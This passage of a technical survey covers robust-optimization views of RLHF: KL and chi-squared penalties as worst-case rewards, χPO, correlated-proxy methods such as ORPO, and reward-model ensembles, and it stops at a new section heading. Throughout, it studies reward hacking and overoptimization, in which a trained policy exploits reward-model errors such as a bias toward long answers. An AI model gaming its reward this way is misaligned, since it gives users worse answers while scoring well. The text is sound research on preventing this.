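How much the shared and separate penalties differ depends on how the policy departs from the baseline. If it departs in unrelated directions on 100 equally common prompts, by the same distance each time, the shared penalty is a tenth of the separate one. If it departs in the same direction on every prompt, for instance by always writing longer answers, the two penalties are equal. A shared budget therefore reduces the penalty on scattered changes but not on systematic ones. This suits RLHF, where a policy that exploits a reward model's bias toward longer answers does so on nearly every prompt.

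Using one $\theta$ for all prompts gives a weaker guarantee than using a separate budget for each prompt. With one $\theta$, the worst-case value bounds only the average reward over the prompts at the frequencies $\rho$. Some prompts may do much worse than this average, and the bound no longer applies if the company's users shift from Python to Rust. Separate budgets bound the reward on each prompt and so cover every mix of those prompts, but the resulting policy may give up reward to guard against combinations of errors that no single $\theta$ could produce.

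## KL and chi-squared penalties as worst-case rewards

The support function turns an uncertainty set into a penalty, and we can also work backward from a penalty to the set that produces it. The KL term in the standard RLHF objective comes from such a set, so ordinary RLHF already maximizes a worst-case reward. The rewards in that set help explain why the KL term often fails to prevent overoptimization.

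### The set behind the KL penalty

For a single prompt and any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \min_{r'} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r'] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r - r')/\beta}\big] \le 1 \Big\}.$$

The proof uses the variational formula for KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \max_{g}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g}\big] \Big\}.$$

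This formula follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. For any function $g$ of the response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{g}}{\pi}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g}\big],$$

with equality when $g = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Now let $e = \hat r - r'$ be the error and set $g = e/\beta$. For every reward in the set, the logarithm on the right is at most zero, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The error $e = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ reaches this limit, and it belongs to the set because the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ averages 1 under the reference policy. The KL penalty is therefore the support function of this set of errors. The constraint applies to each prompt separately, which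 makes the set state-rectangular.

Take the responses A, B and C with scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Response | Probability under the trained policy | Proxy score | Adversary's change | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 1.0 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.2 | +0.56 | 0.76 |

All three responses end up with the same worst-case reward. Taking logarithms of the trained policy, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$, gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \hat r - \text{constant}$. The adversary subtracts this term from $\hat r$, which leaves only the constant. If one response still had a higher reward, the policy could do better by moving probability to it. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) calls this the indifference condition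 and points out that it holds at any Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, all your moves do equally well on average against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. The policy still matters, because if it always answered with A, the adversary would choose a different reward and the worst-case value would fall from 0.76 to 0.45.

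The adversary raises C's reward so that it can lower A's. The proxy already uses the whole budget, since $e^0 = 1$ for every response, so the adversary can lower A's reward only if it raises another. Raising C's adds little to the policy's expected reward because the policy rarely answers with C. The full budget also prevents the adversary from lowering all rewards together, so the set fixes their overall level. The objective therefore needs no separate baseline. The reference policy serves as one, since its KL penalty is zero.

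### How the correspondence was found

Brekelmans and colleagues credit 2014 work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee with the adversarial interpretation of the KL penalty for single-step problems. Later work extended this interpretation to other regularizers and to multi-step problems.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) gives the most general version, which covers every objective that is concave in the occupancy measure, including entropy bonuses and imitation of demonstrations. It proves that the best value of such an objective equals the minimum, over rewards $r'$, of the highest value any policy can earn under $r'$ plus a penalty for choosing $r'$. It also proves that the regularized policy is optimal for an unregularized problem with the worst-case reward. The adversary choosing $r'$ faces no hard limit, but with an entropy bonus, the penalty grows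 exponentially as $r'$ falls below the original reward.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the objective with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being random, equals a worst case over a set of rewards. They use this to show robustness to changed transitions, provided that training uses a more pessimistic reward. Oddly, the uncertainty set excludes the proxy reward $\hat r$ itself. The constraint requires the sum of $e^{(\hat r - r')/\beta}$ over responses, without weighting by a reference policy, to be at most 1, but with three responses, setting $r' = \hat r$ gives a sum of 3.

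Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to a constant. An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform policy by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the number of responses. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it raises every reward in the set. In the example it adds 0.55, so the "worst-case" reward of each response becomes 1.31, higher than any proxy score. Eysenbach and Levine had also argued that stronger regularization might make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues find that it makes the policy more robust when the constraint includes the reference policy again.

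*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, by Derman, Geist and Mannor, goes in the opposite direction, deriving regularizers from sets, and adds a second regularizer, on the value function, for uncertain transitions. The set it associates with the KL penalty lets the reward of each response fall by at most $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This set gives the same worst case for any given policy, but it changes with the policy, so it can't represent a fixed belief about which rewards are plausible. Brekelmans and colleagues derive the set in the exponential constraint above, which is larger and stays the same for all policies. They also derive sets for the α-divergences, which include KL at $\alpha = 1$ and half the chi-squared divergence at $\alpha = 2$.

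### Is the true reward in the KL set?

For every reward in the set, the policy earns at least its KL-penalized proxy value. This is useful only if the true reward is in the set. Since comparisons leave the overall level open, we can add a constant to $r^*$ until it satisfies the constraint, but the constant then appears as a loss in the guarantee. With $e = \hat r - r^*$ as the true error, the variational formula gives

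$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \Big(\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{e/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]\Big).$$

If the errors are small compared with $\beta$, the last bracket is about the variance of the errors divided by $2\beta$, which may be acceptable. But the bracket is very sensitive to rare, large errors. Suppose the reward model is perfect except for one response, which the reference policy gives once in a million samples and the reward model overrates by 10 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket is about 8.6 points. The KL set doesn't plausibly contain this error, and the policy will exploit it. The policy's formula multiplies that response's probability by $e^{100}$, so the policy gives almost nothing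 else.

Like the plain balls, the KL set does not account for which responses labellers compared. This is why, with a uniform reference policy, no value of $\beta$ made the policy prefer the well-tested B to the untested A in the first example.

### From mean squared error to a chi-squared penalty

The one-in-a-million error would barely show up in a test of the reward model on the reference policy's own responses. Its contribution to the mean squared error is $10^2/10^6 = 0.0001$, a root mean squared error of 0.01. A set that is meant to contain every error compatible with good performance on those responses should therefore limit the mean squared error:

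$$\mathcal{R} = \big\{\, r \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \,\big\}.$$

With $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the error in a policy's improvement over the reference policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)\,e\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^2\big]} \le \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

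The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the error that is proportional to $w - 1$ makes both inequalities exact. So the worst-case improvement over the set is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] - \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

This set adapts the $L_2$ ball to text by weighting each response's error by its probability under the reference policy. If the averages run over prompts as well as responses, all prompts share one error budget, so the set is coupled.

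Some methods use $\beta\chi^2$ without the square root. This is also a worst case, but with a penalty of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]/(4\beta)$ on the adversary's errors instead of a limit on them.

The penalties differ little for common responses, but the gap is very large for rare ones. The table shows the penalty for a policy that always gives the same response, with $\beta = 0.1$ for KL and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for the square root of chi-squared.

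| Reference probability of the response | KL penalty | Root chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38 | 10 |

In the last row, the chi-squared penalty is 10 points, which exactly cancels the error in the example. Getting the same penalty from KL would require raising $\beta$ to 0.72, which would also make the policy less selective among ordinary responses. With these settings, the chi-squared penalty is smaller than the KL penalty for the one-in-100 response.

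### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the algorithm, as well as a lack of data, causes overoptimization with a fixed dataset. In their analysis, labellers compare pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward lies between 0 and $R$. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding a chi-squared penalty limits this factor to about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit falls from roughly 22,000 to 11.

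A larger $\beta$ can fix the problem under KL, but it also sacrifices some real reward. If the reference policy gives a response about once in $n$ samples, a dataset of $n$ samples will often miss it, and the reward model might overrate it by a full point. Moving all probability to that response incurs a KL penalty of about $\beta \log n$, so deterring the move takes a $\beta$ of about $1/\log n$, which is 0.14 for 1,000 samples and still 0.07 for a million. With $\beta$ this large, the trained policy also gives up some reward where responses truly differ by about a point. The chi-squared penalty for the same move is about $\beta n$, so a much smaller $\beta$ is enough.

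Huang and colleagues make this precise with an example in which direct preference optimization (DPO) loses reward of order $1/\log n$ for every $\beta$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. In the same example, their own method, $\chi^2$-preference optimization (χPO), loses reward of order $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the loss therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons with DPO, but only quadrupling it with χPO.

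χPO changes one line of DPO. With a KL penalty, the reward that makes a given policy optimal is $\beta\log w$ plus a constant for each prompt, and DPO puts this expression into the reward model's training loss. χPO replaces $\log w$ with $w + \log w$, the expression that results from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The KL part stays because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, where the substitution no longer works. χPO also clips the implied reward differences to the range from $-2R$ to $2R$.

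The guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any comparator $\pi_c$. For a suitable $\beta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model can represent and $V$ bounds the reward differences that those policies imply. As with the max-min policy over a confidence set, only the comparator needs good coverage. A comparator that always gives a one-in-100 response has $1 + \chi^2 = 100$, so matching it takes about 100 times as many comparisons as matching the reference policy. For plain DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class.

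Several weaknesses limit the guarantee's practical use. The factor $e^{2R}$ grows from about 7 at $R = 1$ to about 22,000 at $R = 5$. The best $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coverage, which nobody knows in advance, and choosing $\beta$ without knowing it replaces $\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$ in the bound with $1 + \chi^2$. For long texts, the chi-squared divergence can become extremely large, as can the probability ratios in Zhan and colleagues' coverage bound. The proof also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that, for general preferences, no method can achieve a guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single comparator.

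The guarantee that Liu, Lu and colleagues give for their penalized objective, described earlier, requires the set of available policies to satisfy a convexity condition. Language models do not meet this condition in practice, and Huang and colleagues show that without it, the method can fail in the same example where DPO fails.

Their experiment compares χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarization dataset. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors from three runs.

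| Passes over the data | $\beta$ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

At the usual DPO setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass over the data, DPO and χPO are indistinguishable. Longer training and a smaller $\beta$ hurt DPO far more than χPO. The experiment therefore supports the claim that χPO is harder to over-train, but not the claim that it produces a better policy than well-tuned DPO. Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ also slightly favors χPO, because its penalty adds a second term to the full KL term.

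### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

A mean squared error limit requires the designer to know how far off the proxy's scores are in units of reward. It may be easier to say how well those scores correlate with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is $c > 0$ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition fits overoptimization well, because the proxy can correlate highly with the true reward on familiar responses and differ from it arbitrarily elsewhere.

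To prevent reward hacking, they propose occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\hat r] - \sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $d^\pi$ and $d^{\text{ref}}$ are the occupancy measures of the two policies and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead work out the exact worst case over all rewards with correlation $c$. Let $\tilde r$ be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Their set is

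$$\mathcal{R}_c = \big\{\, r' \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{\text{ref}}}[r'] = 0,\;\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{\text{ref}}}[r'^2] = 1,\;\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{\text{ref}}}[r'\,\tilde r] = c \,\big\}.$$

Fixing the mean and variance loses nothing, because other values would shift and rescale the worst-case value of every policy in the same way.

Liu, Sun and Zheng solve the adversary's problem with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Every reward in the set has the form $r' = c\,\tilde r + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The adversary controls only $u$. With $w = d^\pi/d^{\text{ref}}$, the policy's expected value of $u$ is $\mathbb{E}_{d^{\text{ref}}}[(w-1)u]$. The part of $w-1$ that is proportional to $\tilde r$ has length $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\tilde r]$, and $u$ can't interact with it. By Pythagoras, the remaining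 part has length $\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\tilde r]^2}$, and the worst $u$ points directly against it. The max-min problem is therefore

$$\max_\pi\;\; c\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\tilde r] - \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\tilde r]^2}.$$

If the true reward has correlation $c$ with the proxy, this expression is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

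ORPO gives the penalty a weight of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ relative to the normalized proxy, while the max-min objective gives it $\sqrt{1-c^2}/c$. At $c = 0.9$, the weights are 0.44 and 0.48. At $c = 0.4$, they are 0.92 and 2.29. So the two methods weight the penalty almost equally when the proxy is good, but the max-min objective weights it much more heavily when the proxy is poor.

The max-min penalty also subtracts $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\tilde r]^2$ inside the square root, so a policy incurs no penalty if it departs from the reference policy in exact proportion to the proxy, with $w = 1 + t\,\tilde r$. Such a policy improves the true reward by exactly $tc$ standard deviations, whatever the rest of the true reward is. In the example with A, B and C and a uniform reference policy, $t$ can rise to 0.73, where C's probability reaches zero and the policy answers with A 57% of the time and B 43%. This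 is the max-min policy for any positive correlation below about 0.97. Above that, the max-min policy always answers with A. The ORPO objective gives A a probability of 69% at $c = 0.9$ and 58% at $c = 0.4$.

A single correlation can be a poor summary of a reward model for text. If the model gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones, its scores may correlate well with the true reward even if they don't separate good responses from bad ones on any given prompt. A policy chooses responses, not prompts, so the part of the correlation that comes from differences between prompts doesn't help it choose better. It would make more sense to centre both rewards within each prompt before computing the correlation.

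### Linear rewards and unvisited actions

The set $\mathcal{R}_c$ contains some very implausible rewards, since $u$ can be any function with the right mean, variance and correlation. When designers know which features matter, Liu, Sun and Zheng restrict the adversary to rewards of the form $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ with non-negative weights $\theta$. For fixed multipliers, finding the worst weights is a convex quadratic program. If the features are first transformed to be uncorrelated and equally scaled, the program has a closed-form solution that sets many weights to zero. The remaining weights show which features make the policy vulnerable. With $d$ features, the computation takes time of order $d^3$ and memory of order $d^2$, so the method suits a few named features better than the thousands of features in a language model.

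The two versions differ on pairs that the reference policy never visits, where $d^{\text{ref}}(s,a) = 0$. These pairs don't affect the mean, variance or correlation, so in the general version any policy that visits one has a worst-case value of minus infinity, as with the weighted norms discussed earlier. In the linear version, the variance constraint limits the weights $\theta$, so the worst case stays finite even for unvisited pairs, provided that no combination of the features is zero on every pair that the reference policy does visit. The KL and chi-squared penalties are infinite for any policy that visits a pair the reference policy never does. A language model gives every text a positive probability, so in RLHF the penalties are technically finite, but for many texts they are so large that the policy would never produce those texts.

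The algorithm for the general version has to estimate $w$, so it can't apply the infinite penalty exactly. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. The discriminator's odds estimate $w$, and Liu, Sun and Zheng bound the error at order $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ samples. They report that the original ORPO code trains the discriminator too little, so the policy visits some pairs it should avoid.

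### Tests in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng test their methods in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and tomato watering, and in an RLHF task. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward is based on speed, while the true reward is based on commuting time. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits political cost, which the true reward weights as heavily as infections. The RLHF task uses a 70-million-parameter language model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward.

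The table gives the correlation chosen by grid search for each environment and the resulting weight on the penalty relative to the proxy.

| Environment | Correlation $c$ | Max-min weight, $\sqrt{1-c^2}/c$ | ORPO's formula at the same $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 3.18 | 0.95 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 2.29 | 0.92 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 2.29 | 0.92 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

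Liu, Sun and Zheng trained each method with five random seeds and compared it with ORPO and with a version of ORPO with a better-trained discriminator. The max-min policies had the best worst-case returns over $\mathcal{R}_c$, and the linear version had the best worst-case returns over linear rewards. Both results are unsurprising, since each method did best on the quantity it optimizes. On the true reward, they describe their policies only as competitive with the baselines. That comparison favored ORPO, because its correlation setting was the one with the best true reward, which a designer couldn't observe in practice.

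Better discriminator training alone improved ORPO's worst-case returns and greatly reduced its visits to pairs outside the reference policy's range. Some of the gain over the original ORPO therefore comes from estimating $w$ more accurately, not from the max-min objective. The worst-case returns exclude trajectories that contain such pairs, where the true worst case over $\mathcal{R}_c$ is minus infinity. The paper reports the frequency of those visits separately. The discriminator found no such pairs in Pandemic and Glucose, but Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that it may have missed them.

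In the RLHF task, a baseline that combines several reward models achieved only slightly higher true reward than the reference policy, and its worst-case return was lower than the max-min policy's. The linear version doesn't apply to this task because the reward is a single score.

A broader test in Traffic and Pandemic evaluated the trained policies on 1,000 sampled linear rewards at each of several correlation levels. The general max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. The linear version did best at particular levels, around 0.3 in Traffic and between 0.7 and 0.9 in Pandemic. Its performance fell when the evaluation used features of the true reward that were missing from training, while the general version's hardly changed, so restricting the adversary to known features helps only if the designer has listed the right ones.

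## Uncertainty sets made from several reward models

Most of the uncertainty sets above surround a single fitted reward. Engineers can also train several reward models, $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and use the ensemble as the set. The adversary then only has to compare $K$ numbers, and the set needs no norm or radius. What the policy becomes cautious about depends on how the models differ and on whether the adversary must pick one model for the whole policy or can pick a different one for each response.

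### One model for the whole policy, or one for each response

Suppose two reward models score three responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A policy that maximizes the lowest score of each response always answers with C, which is worth 0.3. A policy that answers with A half the time and B half the time earns an average of 0.5 under both models. No policy has a better worst case than 0.5, because the average of the two models gives A and B 0.5 each and C only 0.3. The two objectives are

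$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_k r_k(x,y)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\; \min_k\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big].$$

The per-response minimum, on the left, is the worst case over a box, the smallest state-action-rectangular set that contains all the models. The box includes the reward (0, 0, 0.3), which gives both A and B a score of 0, although neither model does. The joint minimum, on the right, is the worst case over a coupled set. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, adding every weighted average of the models to this set would not change the worst case.

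If one of the two models is right, the mixture has an average reward of 0.5, but each user gets only one response, and either A or B has zero reward. If A and B could both be bad, C is safer.

The joint minimum has a weakness that appears only with several prompts. In an example with five equally common prompts and five models, each prompt has an ordinary response, which all the models correctly score at 0.5, and a worthless response, which one model scores at 5 and the other four at 0. The model that gives the 5 is different for each prompt. A policy that always gives the worthless response averages 1 under every model, so the joint minimum ranks it above a policy that always gives the ordinary response, which averages 0.5. The per-response minimum scores every worthless response at 0 and so ranks the ordinary responses higher. The joint minimum fails here because the true reward is not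 a weighted average of the five models.

With a KL penalty, the joint problem becomes a search over the weights $w_k$ in such an average. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) applies this to MaxMin RLHF, in which the reward models represent people with different preferences. Swapping the maximum and minimum and inserting the exact solution for the policy gives

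$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)/\beta}\Big],$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In the example with A, B and C, the best weights are one half each. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.2$, the policy gives A, B and C about 42%, 42% and 16%. The per-response minimum with the same penalty gives them about 15%, 15% and 69%.

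### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward. Each rule combines the scores for one response at a time. The table shows each rule's rewards for A, B and C.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu = \frac1K\sum_k r_k$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
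| Minimum | $\min_k r_k$ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mean minus variance, with $\lambda = 1$ | $\mu - \lambda\,\frac1K\sum_k (r_k-\mu)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The mean is not pessimistic, so the policy can exploit a single model's error. If nine models score a bad response at 0 and a tenth scores it at 20, the mean is still 2. The minimum has no parameter to tune, while the variance penalty requires choosing $\lambda$.

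If at least one reward model in an ensemble does not overestimate the reward, the ensemble's lowest score is a lower bound on the true reward. Coste and colleagues argue that using the lowest score prevents overoptimization under this condition, but a policy can raise a lower bound while its true reward falls. For example, if two responses have true rewards of 2 and 1 and lowest scores of 0 and 0.5, moving from the first to the second raises the lowest score but reduces the true reward.

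The argument also requires the models to agree on the level of the scores, which comparisons do not determine. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a minimum or median is meaningless if each model adds its own constant for each prompt. If model 2 scored A, B and C at 10, 11 and 10.3 instead of 0, 1 and 0.3, it would predict the same preferences, but every lowest score would come from model 1, and the rule would select A. The variance penalty would also change, but the mean would rise equally for all responses, so its ranking would stay the same. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the level during training by penalizing the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. Another solution is to subtract the baseline policy's reward under each model before taking the minimum.

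### A formula that connects the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from an adversary whose power depends on a single number. Take one response, and let $p$ be the distribution that gives each of the $K$ scores a probability of $1/K$. The adversary can replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to lower the average score, but pays a price of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. The resulting reward is

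$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\}.$$

Setting $g = -r/\beta$ in the variational formula for KL divergence gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; -\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]}{\beta} - \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging shows that the adversary cannot push the total below $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. It reaches this limit by making $Q$ proportional to $p\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts weight towards the low scores. Therefore

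$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores, and $\kappa_3 = \mathbb{E}_p[(r-\mu)^3]$ measures their skew.

As $\beta$ grows, the adversary can change the distribution less, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean score. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$, and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. The first two terms of the series give the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, which is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

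How good is the variance penalty when they do not? In the earlier case of ten models that disagree about a suspicious response, suppose eight score it at 2 and the other two at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. (Hahami and colleagues divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which would make the variance 2.84.)

| $\beta$ | Exact value | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
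| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%. The variance penalty is too small because it ignores the skew towards low scores. At $\beta = 0.25$ it is far too large and gives a value of −3.92, which is below every member's score. The exact value always lies between the lowest score and the mean, and it is at most $\beta\log K$ above the lowest score. When $\beta$ is small, a low score from a single model can therefore be almost enough to rule out a response.

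Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. With five models, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the variance, and estimates of the skew are even less reliable. They also show that accounting for uncertainty doesn't always lead to pessimism. A common Bayesian interpretation of RLHF gives the same formula with both minus signs removed. At $\beta = 1$, this raises the reward in the example from the mean of 1.2 to 1.78.

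The adversary's $\beta$ doesn't have to equal the policy's KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal to avoid tuning $\lambda$ separately, but acknowledge that they have different roles. In practice, the two values can differ greatly. Coste and colleagues reported PPO training with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a KL coefficient of 0.01, whereas making them equal would have required $\lambda = 50$. Hahami and colleagues report no training experiments, so their paper doesn't show whether equal values would work well.

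### Mixing the nominal reward with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that the pure worst case is too conservative and depends too heavily on getting the uncertainty set right. They give a weight of $\eta$ to a nominal reward $\hat r$, their best single estimate, and the rest to the worst member of the ensemble:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] + (1-\eta)\min_k \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

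This looks like a compromise between two objectives, but it is also an ordinary max-min objective over a smaller set. Since the nominal reward doesn't depend on $k$, it can move inside the minimum:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] + (1-\eta)\min_k \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k] = \min_k \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\eta\,\hat r + (1-\eta)\,r_k\big].$$

Each member moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the nominal reward, so $1-\eta$ acts like a radius. In the first example, with model 1 as the nominal reward and no KL penalty, the best policy still mixes A and B equally when $\eta$ is below one half. When $\eta$ is above one half, both adjusted models score A higher than B, so the best policy always answers with A.

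To save memory, Yan and colleagues use a single language model with five output heads and train each head on a different random fifth of the data. Each head outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over the reward. For each response, the nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. The training targets put all five heads on a common scale, so their rewards don't differ by arbitrary constants.

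They interpret a small standard deviation as confidence. However, their loss on any training example averages to the squared error of the predicted mean plus the squared standard deviation, so minimizing it pushes the standard deviation towards zero even when labels are noisy. Whether the standard deviation stays large for unfamiliar responses depends on how the network generalizes.

Their formula uses the joint minimum, but their discussion describes selecting the lowest reward among the heads, which suggests the per-response minimum. In the example with five prompts, the two minimums would lead to opposite policies.

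Yan and colleagues also defend the minimum by considering a reward model that outputs pure noise. A constant reward would leave the policy unchanged, and the minimum of several random scores is closer to constant than a single score. This is true, but it favors the mean even more. If five heads each output independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their minimum is about 0.67 and that of their mean is about 0.45. The case for the minimum therefore has to rest on overestimates being more harmful than underestimates, which Yan and colleagues also argue.

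### Pessimism from an ensemble of DPO policies

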